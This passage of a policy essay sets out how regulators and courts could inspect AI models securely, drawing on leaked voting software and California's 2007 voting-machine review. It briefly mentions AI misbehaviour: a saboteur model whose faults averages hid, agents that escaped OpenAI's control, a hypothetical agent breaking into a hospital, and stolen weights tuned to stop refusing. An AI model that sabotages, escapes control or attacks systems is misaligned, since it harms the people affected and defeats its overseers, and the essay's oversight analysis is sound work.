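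In practice, each side would produce its own figures and a judge would struggle to choose between them. The cost of recreating a model is also a poor measure of how much it would help the plaintiff. But the example shows why someone requesting access should propose strict handling terms from the start, since those terms can make an unreasonable request reasonable.

### Model terms for an AI inspection

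An authority could start from these terms:

- The request lists the questions, the version of the model and the materials needed, and an expert explains in writing why they are necessary. Pickett succeeded with such a statement, and the defendant in the ballistics case failed without one.
- A judge or regulator sets the terms in a binding order and settles disagreements quickly. In Pickett's case, private negotiations used up months and failed.
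- The material stays on isolated computers that the developer provides. Both sides in Pickett's case accepted this, and so did the authors suing OpenAI.
- Inspectors can run the system, type notes and take away a limited number of excerpts. Adams could not have done a rigorous review of TrueAllele by reading and handwriting alone.
- Anyone supervising the inspection watches only for copying and does not tell the developer what the inspectors are examining. Cybergenetics' first terms would have revealed the defence's strategy to the prosecution's witness.
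- Inspectors can consult named colleagues who accept the same duties, as Pickett's defence proposed.
- Inspectors have no commercial interest in a competing product and do not work on one for a fixed period afterwards, but academic research does not disqualify them. Cybergenetics' wider ban could have excluded some of the best reviewers.
- Penalties depend on fault and actual harm. The automatic $1,000,000 in Pickett's case would have deterred careful experts too.
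- The inspectors' programs and results have a backup that the developer cannot read or delete. The newspapers suing OpenAI lost much of the value of 150 hours' work without one.
- The developer gives the inspectors a list of its relevant databases and logs, and a senior employee confirms in writing that it is complete. In the Meta case, the authors found an important database by chance.
- The developer can offer a substitute only if it answers the same question. Workday offered data used to train part of its software, which would not show whom the software had rejected.

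If a developer refuses all workable terms, the authority may be able to stop people from relying on the system instead of forcing disclosure. Houston's school district used secret software to score its teachers and dismissed some who scored low. Under a protective order, the teachers' expert saw more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge declined to order the software company to disclose its secrets, and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

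## Protecting model weights during an inspection

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they have leaked. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards and train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later fixes a fault in the model, the fix won't reach the stolen copy.

The thief would still need suitable computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Most individuals couldn't get that much hardware, but a rival company or a government could. The commercial damage would fade as newer models overtook the stolen one, but the stolen model would still be dangerous if it could help someone build a weapon.

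Hackers and dishonest employees already threaten the weights, so the important question is how much risk an inspection adds. Past leaks show where the weak points are, but they are poor evidence of how often inspections leak, because inspections that go well are rarely reported.

### Breaches at government agencies

Commissioner Giancarlo argued in his dissent from the CFTC's 2016 proposal that the agency could not keep trading code safe. He cited stolen personnel records, missing thumb drives, and an attack that crashed the CFTC's servers a few hours after firms learned that the plan was going ahead. The last example is weak because it was a denial-of-service attack, which makes a server unavailable but does not copy anything from it.

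He also wrote that hackers had recently breached the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). But according to the House Science Committee, a foreign government had hacked senior FDIC officials' computers in 2011 and kept its access for at least a year, while the incident that the agency reported in February 2016 involved an employee who copied sensitive data. The FDIC was responsible for 10 of the 16 major security incidents at federal agencies in the 2016 fiscal year. Nextgov's *FDIC leads agencies in major cyber incidents* (2017) linked them to a flaw that let people download personal information to removable storage.

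Giancarlo's worry persisted after his dissent. In 2017, the Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems the year before, and companies again objected to giving regulators their trading code, according to Fox Business' *Regulators fret about cyber risk after SEC hack*.

These breaches happened where agencies stored their ordinary records, not during inspections. They are a good reason not to let an agency keep a copy of the weights, but much weaker evidence against letting its staff examine a model on the developer's computers.

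### Copied voting software

On January 7, 2021, four employees of the data-forensics firm SullivanStrickler spent about seven hours copying software and data from voting equipment in Coffee County, Georgia. Sidney Powell, a lawyer working with Donald Trump's legal team, had hired the firm, which billed $26,220.64 for the day and the drive. The equipment they copied included the central server, which sets up each election and adds up the results.

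*Declaration of Kevin Skoglund* (2022), written for plaintiffs suing over the security of Georgia's voting system, gives the best account of what happened next. The firm put the files on a commercial file-sharing site, and six people had downloaded some of them by late February. In April it sent a hard drive to Michigan by FedEx, where someone made another copy. In June another man downloaded the files using a colleague's login, and he later testified that they were on a computer at his home in Montana. At least ten people received the software within six months, and Skoglund concluded that nobody could regain control of it.

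The visit was not an authorised inspection, although it may have looked like one. The county's election director and a member of its election board let the visitors in, but Skoglund knew of no authorisation. According to Lawfare, state investigators also allege in a report that the copying lacked lawful authority.

The visitors also altered the evidence. They copied data without a write-blocker, a small device that lets data out of a computer but not in, and changed some data on the server in the process. Later that month, other visitors set the server's clock back 75 days and left it that way. Inspectors of an AI model should work on a copy and leave the original untouched.

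Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, was entitled to attend a software update in 2021, but state officials had refused to admit the public. *People v. Peters* (Judge Tow, 2026) describes the evidence at her trial. Peters falsely told her staff that a man named Gerald Wood was a new administrative assistant, and had her deputy get him a badge and switch off the security cameras. An outsider who had already downloaded the Coffee County files used the badge to pose as Wood and copied the server before and after the update. Some of Mesa County's passwords later appeared online.

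A jury convicted Peters on seven of ten charges. The appeal court upheld the convictions in April 2026 but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had partly punished her for what she had said. The governor then shortened the sentence, and she left prison in June, according to Riccardi (2026), in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*. Peters had legitimate access and used it to get someone else past the controls, so this was also not a failure of authorised inspection.

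In Antrim County, Michigan, a proposal to allow a marijuana shop tied 262 to 262 in November 2020, then passed by one vote when officials ran the ballots through the machines again. A voter sued and asked to copy the voting equipment. The county warned that people might use the copies to work out how the software functioned. The judge wrote that confirming the election's accuracy mattered more, and that a protective order could safeguard the manufacturer's secrets (Antrim County Circuit Court, *Decision and Order Regarding Plaintiff's Motion*, 2020).

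The order restricted the use and distribution of the copies but did not say where to keep them. Eight months later, a copy appeared at a public event held by Mike Lindell, a businessman who claimed that the 2020 election was stolen. Harri Hursti, a voting-security expert who attended, found that the date and name attached to it matched the court's evidence, according to Talking Points Memo. Copies from Antrim and Mesa were soon online for anyone to download. The manufacturer, Dominion, supplied about 30 states, and the release gave hackers a system to practise on, the Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald.

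The judge had allowed the voter's side to publish its findings, according to *Michigan election officials slam report on votes in Antrim County*, so some of the information was public by then. But Talking Points Memo described the copies themselves as sealed until the event.

Some of the same people also handled both the lawful and unlawful copies. Skoglund found that people who had worked on the Antrim material used the same file-sharing account for the Coffee County files. Stefanie Lambert, the lawyer who arranged for the hard drive to go to Michigan, was later removed from a lawsuit involving Dominion after passing on documents under a court protective order. ABC News' *Pro-Trump lawyer removed from Dominion case after leaking documents* reports that she said she had given them to "law enforcement". Many ended up on social media.

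In both cases where authorised access went wrong, the court let one side hold its own copy and relied on an order to control what happened to it. The Antrim judge could have preserved the evidence just as well by having a neutral expert keep the copies and making both sides examine them in one place.

### Four ways to give access

An inspector can examine weights without taking a copy away, and there are several ways to arrange it.

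| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | What inspectors can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the developer's systems at its offices | The developer trusts the inspectors not to take anything; they trust it not to watch or interfere | Almost anything that employees can do | Travel, supervision and the inspectors' time |
| An offline machine in a locked room | Both trust whoever guards the room and set up the machine | Anything the machine can run, but no web tools or outside services | A set of chips reserved for the inspection |
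| Remote access through an interface | The developer trusts the interface to hold back the weights; the inspectors trust that the replies are genuine | Whatever the interface offers, possibly including gradients and fine-tuning | Building a safe interface |
| Protected hardware | Both trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved program | Tests written in advance | Special equipment, and checking the program |

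Inspectors who work at the developer's offices sign confidentiality agreements and receive accounts with limited permissions, much as new employees would. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. They expect such visits to be more flexible and efficient than remote access. They also note that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies often recruit from one another. But a developer has less leverage over inspectors than over its employees, so the inspectors' confidentiality duties probably need legal backing.

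An offline machine adds a physical barrier. The developer loads the weights onto it, disconnects it from every network, and blocks the ports that could take a storage drive. The inspectors bring in their test programs on a drive that someone checks first, run them, and take out only the results a reviewer has approved. TrueAllele's code would fit on an ordinary laptop, but a trillion-weight model might need 16 large chips. If each chip cost $3 an hour, six eight-hour days would cost about $2,300. That is probably much less than the inspectors' time would cost, though fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as many chips.

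With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Inspectors send an instruction, such as "run these 500 questions and apply this probe", to an interface that runs it and returns the scores. Casper and colleagues describe a useful variation in which inspectors get full access to a mock model, write and correct their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real model.

An interface can reveal a model's weights without sending them. Suppose one small part of a model multiplies each of two inputs by a hidden weight and adds the results. If the interface shows that inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 4, the weights must be 3 and 1. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. Someone who saw the exact numbers entering and leaving it for 10,000 sufficiently different sets of inputs could, in principle, solve for all of them.

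Casper and colleagues think a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a small sample of weights is probably harmless, while some values other than weights could be enough to rebuild part of the model. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build a secure interface flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

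### Limiting how much data can leave

A simpler protection is to limit how much data can leave each day. For the trillion-weight model, the figures are:

size = 1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

copying at 1 gigabit per second = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

copying under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 = 1,000 days

Without a limit, a thief could copy the model three times in the seven hours that the visitors spent in Coffee County. The limit would stretch the theft to almost three years, giving the developer plenty of time to notice. It also slows the reconstruction of weights from returned values, because the thief needs roughly as many values as there are weights to recover.

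Stealing the weights could take less than 1,000 days. A thief who stored each weight in half a byte would lose some quality but finish in 500 days. Ten inspectors with separate allowances could finish in 100 days by working together, so the limit should apply to the whole inspection. It also has to cover every way out of the system, since someone could otherwise copy the weights to a hard drive and carry it out.

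Even a perfect limit on outgoing data would not stop small leaks. A description of how the developer trains its models might take up 100 kilobytes, and a daily allowance of one gigabyte has room for 10,000 of those. The Mesa County passwords leaked in a screenshot. Only a person who reads the results before they leave the room has much chance of catching leaks like these. Nothing in the room can prevent an inspector from remembering a clever method, so the rules on working for competitors still matter.

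The limit also restricts legitimate inspections. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each word, at two bytes per number, a 1,000-word transcript produces 20 megabytes of internal activity. Fifty transcripts would use up the day's allowance. Inspectors should therefore analyse the activity where the model runs and export only the conclusions, such as a probe's score for each answer.

### Protected hardware

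A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the computer. It is meant to replace trust in people with trust in a chip. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), it keeps the program and data intact even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how an inspection could work:

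1. The hardware starts up from an approved set of software and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key, which stays inside, can unlock it.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the public key. Outsiders compare the software with the approved version and check the signature against the chip manufacturer's key.
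3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this hardware can read them, and sends them in.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights and runs the audit program on them in a sealed-off space, using the inspector's test data.
5. The program releases one overall result, such as a score.

The developer has to check the audit program carefully, because it could output weights disguised as results. Releasing only a single score leaves very little room to hide them.

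But a single score is also a serious limitation. In Anthropic's saboteur exercise, the averages hid what could be seen in the worst transcripts, and an inspector using this design would have had no transcripts to read. The design can also shrink the model by storing its weights less precisely, test the smaller version, and certify which model it came from. The smaller version is probably good enough for a benchmark score, but less so for detecting a rare fault that might depend on small differences between the two versions.

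The hardware can also leak information. Attackers can sometimes infer what a chip is doing from its timing or power use, and *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that the time a language model takes to produce each piece of text can reveal something about the text's content. Such attacks could expose the inspector's secret questions if the developer has the machine, or the weights if a regulator has it.

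### Pilots and standards in 2025 and 2026

Companies already use protected hardware for ordinary AI services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model on such hardware and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt Microsoft has approved. Anthropic has published a design that would also keep users' questions and the model's answers private. The 2026 paper concludes that the approach is becoming practical for running language models, which is simpler than auditing them.

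*Agentic Witnessing* goes further by assigning the inspection to an AI auditor, which can report findings in words instead of a single score. In one example, a summary claimed there was proof that the software worked, but the auditor found no build outputs or execution logs. The auditor still relied on outside AI services, but the paper predicts that leading developers will soon offer their models on protected hardware.

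Tests closer to a real model audit have been modest. Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot that used only a small language model, which provides little evidence about whether the method would work on one a thousand times larger. They want leading developers to pilot the more demanding kinds of audit. For now, they recommend methods that other industries already use, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, although the inspectors would need a way to check the summary.

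Brundage and colleagues say the standards for working with outside assessors are still at an early stage. The EU's 2026 regulation on model evaluations specifies more clearly what the Commission can demand, but the Commission has not yet carried out an evaluation under it.

Until protected hardware has been shown to work on large models, an inspector who needs to explore a model freely should probably work on an offline machine at the developer's premises. Remote access is enough for a narrower job, such as fine-tuning a copy on solved hacking challenges to see whether its score rises. Protected hardware suits a fixed test that inspectors want to repeat on each new version.

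### When the developer controls the room

Most of these arrangements protect the developer better than the inspector. A developer that owns the machines can see which questions the inspectors ask and train the next version to answer them well. It can also supply slow computers or stop the work early. OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' search results on a machine that OpenAI had provided, and such an erasure can ruin an inspection even if it is accidental. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

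Fine-tuning is especially easy to undermine. If a developer trains a copy on the inspector's examples but chooses poor settings, the model will seem to have no hidden ability. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes one check, in which the inspector slips in examples that teach the model an unusual response to a secret phrase, then tries the phrase on the finished copy. This catches a developer that skipped the training, but not one that did it badly. Running the same training on an older model, as in the hacking example, offers some protection, as long as the developer cannot tell which result the inspector hopes for.

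Protected hardware could help here, because it can hide the test questions from the developer just as it hides the weights from the inspector. With the other arrangements, inspectors can hold back some questions until the last day, so the developer has no time to prepare for them.

The EU regulation lets the Commission make a developer stop logging what evaluators do. This keeps the evaluators' questions confidential, but it removes evidence that would help trace a leak. Skoglund could name many of the people who had the Coffee County files because the file-sharing site had recorded their downloads. A better solution is to keep the logs but give them to a third party, such as a court-appointed expert, who would open them only if there were signs of a leak or of interference by the developer. Each inspector would need a separate login for this to work. The man who downloaded the Coffee County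 files in June used a colleague's login, and Skoglund learned about it from his testimony.

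## Running an inspection and publishing its findings

In 2007 California had 42 outside researchers inspect three voting systems, then published the findings. The state and the University of California controlled the rooms where the researchers worked, so the manufacturers had little chance to interfere once the inspection began. Some still slowed it down by sending material late.

### From criteria to decisions

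Secretary of State Debra Bowen published draft criteria for comment in March. They relied partly on standards that no law explicitly required manufacturers to meet, and she dropped those standards after reading the comments. The final plan, described in the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), judged security, accuracy and reliability by 2002 federal standards that state law already imposed. Manufacturers therefore could not complain that the state had invented new rules for machines it had already approved.

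| Date in 2007 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 22 | Bowen publishes the draft criteria |
| March 26 | Manufacturers get 30 days to supply working systems, source code and money for the review |
| May 9 | The state publishes the final plan and names the lead reviewers |
| May 31 | Work begins under a contract with the University of California |
| June 7 | The Sequoia code team receives its source code |
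| June 12 to July 10 | Another team attacks the Sequoia machines |
| July 20 | All teams deliver their reports |
| July 27 | The state publishes the attack-test reports |
| July 30 | Public hearing |
| August 2 | The state publishes the source-code reports |
| August 3 | Bowen announces her decisions |

Under the plan, a public draw would decide which systems the reviewers tested first. The draw would use the method that sets the order of candidates on a ballot. If a manufacturer had not delivered its system, the reviewers would move on to the next one.

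Matt Bishop of UC Davis oversaw the attack tests and the accessibility review. David Wagner of UC Berkeley oversaw the work on documents and source code. They divided the researchers as follows:

- **Documents:** two or three people per system read the manuals and the reports of earlier federal and state testers.
- **Source code:** six people reviewed Diebold's code, four reviewed Hart InterCivic's and eight reviewed Sequoia's.
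- **Attack tests:** one group of eight tried to break into the Diebold and Hart machines, and another group of eight took Sequoia's.
- **Accessibility:** two experts examined all three systems, with help from volunteer voters who had a range of disabilities.

The plan promised each team at least three weeks. It also told the code reviewers and attackers to share their leads, so that each group could follow up what the other noticed. But Sequoia's machines were in Sacramento, and the reviewers of its code were in Berkeley. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) reports that the reviewers had very limited access to the machines and could not compile the whole program. They depended on the attack team to try things out.

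The Berkeley team worked in a locked room with an alarm. They put the drives holding the code in a safe whenever they left, and not even cleaners could enter. In Sacramento, Bishop's *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* (2007) divided the computers into two unconnected networks. Machines with red labels held the code and the findings, and machines with green labels could reach the internet. Testers moved software from green to red machines on drives with blue labels, and had to wipe a drive before connecting it to a green machine again. At the end, they gave the state a copy of everything and wiped or shredded what they still had.

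Up to 40 members of the public at a time could watch the attack testers on four cameras from an observation room, with the sound off to protect the manufacturers' secrets, according to Zambon (2007), in *Questions persist about California vote system review*.

### One flaw in each system

An attack test exposed the most striking flaw in Sequoia's voting system. Before an election, officials check a touchscreen machine by switching it to a test mode and comparing its count with votes they know. In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues wrote malicious firmware that could detect this mode, count correctly during the test and introduce errors during real voting.

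The researchers also found a way to install the cheating firmware. Officials loaded the ballot onto each machine from a memory cartridge, whose contents the machine did not check properly. A doctored cartridge could make the machine run the attackers' instructions and replace its firmware without anyone noticing. Volkswagen's software had to infer from speed and distance whether a car was being tested, whereas a Sequoia machine received that information directly. The researchers had written the cheating firmware themselves, so this was evidence that someone could rig the machine and pass the official check, not that Sequoia had done so.

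Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues found the flaw in Hart's system by reading its source code, as they report in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (2007). After an election, county staff connect the polling-place machines to an office computer running a program called SERVO, which backs up their data and checks that they are working correctly. SERVO treated whatever the machines sent as safe, so someone who had taken over one machine could use it to take over SERVO, and then use SERVO to reprogram every other machine in the county. The reviewers tested parts of this attack but ran out of time to try all of it, so the evidence for it is slightly weaker than for the Sequoia attack, which the testers had working.

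*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) found Diebold's flaw by comparing two sets of documents. To get federal approval, the company had given a testing laboratory the security rules that it would require counties to follow. The rules in the manuals for counties were considerably weaker. The laboratory had approved the system on the assumption that its users would take precautions that the manuals did not tell them to take. Nobody could have found this by reading the code or attacking a machine.

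Diebold's code also had serious faults. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* explained that Diebold's touchscreen machines stored votes in the order people cast them and timestamped each one. An official who could read those records and knew the order in which people had voted could work out how each person voted.

### Making the manufacturers cooperate

Manufacturers cooperated mainly because a voting system needed the state's approval to be sold or stay in use in California. Bowen could withdraw approval from a system she found defective or unacceptable. She also warned in her plan that she could restrict systems kept out of the review, for example by allowing touchscreen machines only for disabled voters and requiring a full manual check of their paper records. Manufacturers and Los Angeles County withdrew four of the eight systems on the original list, saying they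 would not use those versions in 2008.

The state had prepared for a refusal when it approved ES&S's InkaVote Plus system in 2006, by requiring the company to hand over a working system and its source code within 30 days of any demand. The state had to promise confidentiality first, but it alone decided the terms after consulting the company. In the Pickett case, the two sides spent months arguing about terms because nobody had settled them in advance.

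ES&S sent some equipment and nothing else. Bowen repeated her demand on May 7, June 8 and June 15. On June 21 she wrote to Iron Mountain, the independent company that stored a copy of the code in escrow, and asked for it. State law required manufacturers to deposit their vote-counting code in escrow, and in 2004 the legislature had given the Secretary of State broad power to see it. According to the California Secretary of State's *Election Systems & Software, Inc. Violates State Certification* (2007), this was apparently the first time any state had needed to request code from escrow.

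ES&S agreed to take part four days later and delivered everything the next day. The timing suggests that the escrow request helped, although the company was also facing the loss of its approval. But Bowen's deputy, Lowell Finley, said the escrowed copy differed from the code that the state had approved. ES&S blamed a typographical error, and the Los Angeles County clerk, Conny McCormack, complained that Finley had gone to the media without asking the company for an explanation.

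By then the university's researchers had no time left to examine InkaVote. Bowen withdrew the system's approval in August and then hired a consulting firm, which brought in the security company atsec to review the code and attack the machines. The testers removed the machine's security seals with household chemicals and tools, then put the seals back without leaving a trace. They also opened one lock with a common office item and changed the election settings to turn off the warning for voters who mark too many candidates.

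Bowen held another hearing in November and approved the system on January 2, 2008, about five weeks before the presidential primary. Los Angeles County could use it to print ballots for voters who needed the audio equipment and to warn voters about mistakes, but not to count votes. ES&S's system was still inspected, but because of the company's delay, the country's largest county didn't know until January whether it could use its machines.

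Other late deliveries went unpunished. Hoke and Kettyle received two of Diebold's main sets of technical documents on July 13, more than a month late and on the day they were due to stop analysing and start writing. They still studied the most important parts. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security specialist Schneier warned that manufacturers would learn to hold back their most vulnerable code until the reviewers ran out of time. He added a note the next day that InkaVote had lost its approval, so manufacturers could be punished for failing to deliver at all, but not for delivering just late enough to spoil the work.

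### Whether the attacks were realistic

County officials and manufacturers objected that the testers had advantages no real attacker would have. Steve Weir, who headed the state association of election officials, said that giving hackers the code, the manuals and unlimited access to the machines was "like giving a burglar the keys to your house". Schneier (2007), in *California Voting Machine Audit Results*, replied that it was more like giving a burglar the plans of the lock, and that a good lock should stay secure even then.

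The more serious part of the objection was that the testers had left out the seals, locked storage and staff procedures that counties use to keep people away from the machines. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explained that the attack teams made no assumptions about such safeguards. A team might therefore succeed in a laboratory with an attack that a poll worker would have noticed.

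The reviewers had good reasons for both choices. Vigna and colleagues had instructions to assume that attackers knew everything about the system, because real attackers might learn it over many years, from an insider, or from files posted online by mistake. The copying of voting software in Georgia later confirmed that this assumption was reasonable. The published plan had also called for attackers with the complete source code, so the rules did not change during the review.

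The source-code reports strengthened this answer. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, argued that the testers succeeded because the machines' own protections did not work, not because they had cheated. For example, almost all of Sequoia's encryption keys were built into the software and were apparently the same in every machine it shipped. Someone who got hold of a similar machine in another state could extract the keys that protected elections in California. The testers also tried at least one ordinary safeguard, the seals that Sequoia's own staff had put on the machines, and easily got past them.

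The objection is still right that the tests could not show how likely anyone was to steal an election. They established that the machines' own safeguards were inadequate. Blaze and colleagues had not examined any county's procedures, and wrote that the practical danger depended heavily on those procedures. Inguva and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether California should use Hart's system.

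The inspection would have been more convincing if the testers had run the main attacks twice, first on an unprotected machine and then under a typical county's rules. If the attacks had failed the second time, officials would have known which safeguards were essential.

### Too little time

Schneier quotes Bishop's own statement that "the major problem with this study is time". The attack teams had about a month, some documents reached them too late to be useful, and they never received some software that would have helped. Schneier called the schedule ridiculous and concluded that Bowen's office had no idea how to run a security review.

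Some of this criticism is unfair to Bowen. State law prevented her from withdrawing a system's approval less than six months before an election, and California had moved its primary up to February 5, 2008, so she had to decide by early August 2007. But two months passed between her notice to the manufacturers and the start of the work, and she could have used those months better if the manufacturers had delivered on time.

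The Sequoia code shows how far the time fell short. It had more than 800,000 lines, and Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer could inspect about 100 lines an hour in ideal conditions:

time needed = 800,000 ÷ 100 = 8,000 hours

time available = 8 people × 6 weeks × 40 hours = 1,920 hours

Working normal hours and doing nothing else, the team could have read less than a quarter of the code. (At the same speed, one person could read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines in about ten months, not the eight and a half years that its co-founder estimated.)

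So they examined only the parts that mattered most for security, looking for evidence that someone could tamper with them. Once they had strong evidence of one kind of weakness, they moved on to another part of the system. They warned that this method was particularly unlikely to find a backdoor that a dishonest programmer had carefully hidden.

The method worked because the systems were so weak. One successful attack is enough to show that a machine is insecure, and a short review can find one. Finding nothing in six weeks would have been poor evidence that the machines were safe. Schneier thought California had been lucky in this respect, and he was probably right.

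### Public and confidential reports

The reviewers had to convince the public that the flaws were real without teaching anyone to exploit them or revealing the manufacturers' trade secrets, so they wrote two versions. The public report on Sequoia's code describes each weakness and its consequences. Where it omits a file name, function name or line number, a numbered mark refers to a confidential annex. An official with both documents could check every claim, and other readers could see where details had been left out. Vigna and colleagues similarly kept the detailed list of their attacks in a confidential report.

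A good example is Sequoia's home-made method of encrypting passwords, which added three letters to the end. Wagner told an audience that it would turn "sekret" into "sekretXYZ", but that XYZ were not the real letters. Anyone could understand from this how bad the method was, and only an attacker would have wanted the real letters.

Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of E-voting*, wrote that they had to show how deep the problems went without providing a "road map" for attackers. Without those details, outside experts could not repeat the attacks and had to trust the reviewers. Trusting them was easier because many independent researchers took part and different teams found similar mistakes in all three systems.

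Under the security plan, manufacturers could treat information as proprietary only if the state agreed that it was. The reviewers promised not to discuss their findings until the state published the final report or 45 days had passed, whichever came first, so the state could delay disclosure but not prevent it. The METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents had less protection, because the company could remove non-public information from their report.

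California handled the order of publication less well. It held the public hearing on July 30, after releasing the attack-test reports but before releasing the source-code reports. The code reviewers could not publicly answer the charge that the attacks were unrealistic until the hearing was over. The state published the source-code reports on August 2, the day before Bowen's decision, and had still not published the document reviews. Manufacturers and counties could speak at the hearing, but they could respond to only part of the evidence.

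### What the state did next

Bowen announced her decisions minutes before the legal deadline. She withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions. Government Technology reported that counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreen machines for early voting, but on election day could use only one per polling place, for disabled voters. Officials had to hand-count every vote cast on those machines. Hart's touchscreen machines had lighter restrictions. All three makers' paper-ballot scanners stayed in use, with stricter security and more checking of the results.

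Before the February primary, counties also had to reinstall all the software from trusted copies, in case someone had already tampered with it. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the manufacturers had to pay for the additional manual counts.

The manual count was the best of these conditions because it did not depend on the reviewers finding every flaw. Counting the paper records could reveal that someone had installed the vote-changing firmware Vigna and colleagues wrote, provided voters had checked what the machine printed. New seals and locks were a weaker remedy. Blaze doubted that extra precautions could make the voting systems acceptably secure and thought the systems needed a complete redesign.

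The state revised the conditions several times over the next two years. In August 2019 it withdrew its remaining approvals for Diebold's systems, by then sold as Premier, according to the California Secretary of State. The review sharply reduced how much election results depended on insecure machines, though it did not quickly remove them from use.

### Florida's search for missing votes

Florida had a much narrower question. In November 2006, a candidate won by 369 votes in a congressional district that included Sarasota County. About 18,000 ballots in the county recorded no vote in that race. The share was about 15% on the county's ES&S touchscreen machines but only about 2.5% on paper absentee ballots. If people using the machines had skipped the race as rarely as absentee voters did, there would have been about 15,000 more votes, easily enough to change the result.

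The losing candidate, Christine Jennings, asked a court for the machines' source code, and the judge refused. The state separately asked eight computer scientists, including Bishop and Wagner, to examine the firmware and find out whether it had caused or contributed to the missing votes. In February 2007 they reported unanimously that it had not. They found security flaws, but none that explained the missing votes in Sarasota.

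This negative finding deserves more confidence than a clean result in California would have. The Florida team knew that any fault must have lost thousands of votes in one race, on many machines, without affecting most other races. With a description that specific, reviewers can follow a vote through the relevant code and rule out possible causes one at a time, whereas reviewers checking whether a machine is secure have to consider everything that any attacker might try.

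However, the finding did not show that the machines were secure, that their screens worked properly, or that the ballot was easy to use. It also depended on the machines having run the firmware the team examined. The ballot's layout probably caused the missing votes. The race for Congress appeared at the top of a screen mostly taken up by the race for governor, and many voters seem to have missed it. The US Government Accountability Office later tested the machines at Congress's request and also found no fault that would explain the missing votes.

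If Florida had asked whether its machines were secure, the team could have answered no and left people believing that insecure machines had lost the votes.

### A procedure for inspecting an AI model

Suppose that a regulator wants to inspect an AI agent that can operate its customers' computers. This ten-week timetable avoids the main mistakes in California:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The regulator publishes the question, the materials it needs, what it assumes attackers can do, and the possible consequences |
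| Week 1 | Inspectors read the documents, logs and the developer's own test results, and decide what to test |
| Weeks 2 to 5 | One group tests the model and its internals while another attacks the finished product, in the same place |
| Week 6 | People from outside each group repeat its most serious findings, and the inspectors write a draft |
| Weeks 7 and 8 | The developer checks the draft and replies |
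| Week 9 | The regulator publishes the full public report with the reply, and then holds a hearing |
| Week 10 | The regulator announces its decision and reasons |

The question an inspection is meant to answer determines most of how it should be run. "Did last month's update cause the agent to break into a hospital?" is like Florida's question, and inspectors can answer it by comparing the two versions on the same task. "Can an attacker make this agent break into other systems?" is like California's. To answer it, inspectors should repeat each successful attack with the product's normal filters and monitoring switched on. The developer could not then dismiss the results as unrealistic, and the regulator would learn which safeguards blocked the attacks.

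The ten weeks should begin only when the developer has delivered everything on the list. If material arrives late, the inspection should run longer by the same amount, and the regulator should be able to restrict the product in the meantime. California could not move its deadline, so every late delivery left the reviewers less time, with no penalty for the manufacturer. Escrow would also discourage delay, but it would create another copy of the model's weights that someone could steal. Requiring the developer to keep a sealed copy on its own premises would be safer.

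Before the regulator publishes its findings, the developer should be able to reply with corrections of fact, explanations, and details of any repairs it has made. The regulator should give the developer enough detail to reproduce each problem. The developer should not be able to edit or veto the findings, but the regulator can print any disagreement next to the finding. Hearing from the developer first also protects the regulator from embarrassing mistakes, such as reporting a file as suspicious when it was only mislabeled.

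The public report should state the question, the access and time that the inspectors had, what they tried, and how often it worked. The exact prompts and code for an attack belong in a confidential annex, with numbered references as in the Sequoia report. Details of an AI attack may need to be shared confidentially with more people than those of a voting-machine flaw, because a prompt that defeats one company's model sometimes works on other companies' models. The regulator should warn those companies before it publishes.

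Negative results need the same care. If the agent attempts no break-ins in 300 runs of a task, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that it attempts one in fewer than 1% of runs of that task. They cannot conclude that the agent is safe, or even that it would behave the same way on a different task. A developer will be tempted to advertise the result as a general approval, so the inspectors should state in the report's first paragraph what the finding does not cover.

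Before the inspection, the regulator should decide how it will respond to each kind of result. A ban should not be the only option, because banning a product that hospitals or businesses rely on may do more harm than the flaw, and everyone involved will know it. Bowen's manual count suggests a better option. If inspectors find that an attacker can take over the agent, the regulator could let customers keep using it to read files and draft messages, but require a person to approve every command that changes another system. This would limit the damage from the attacks the inspectors found and from many they missed, as long as the person approving the commands reads them.

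## Checking that the inspected version is the one in use

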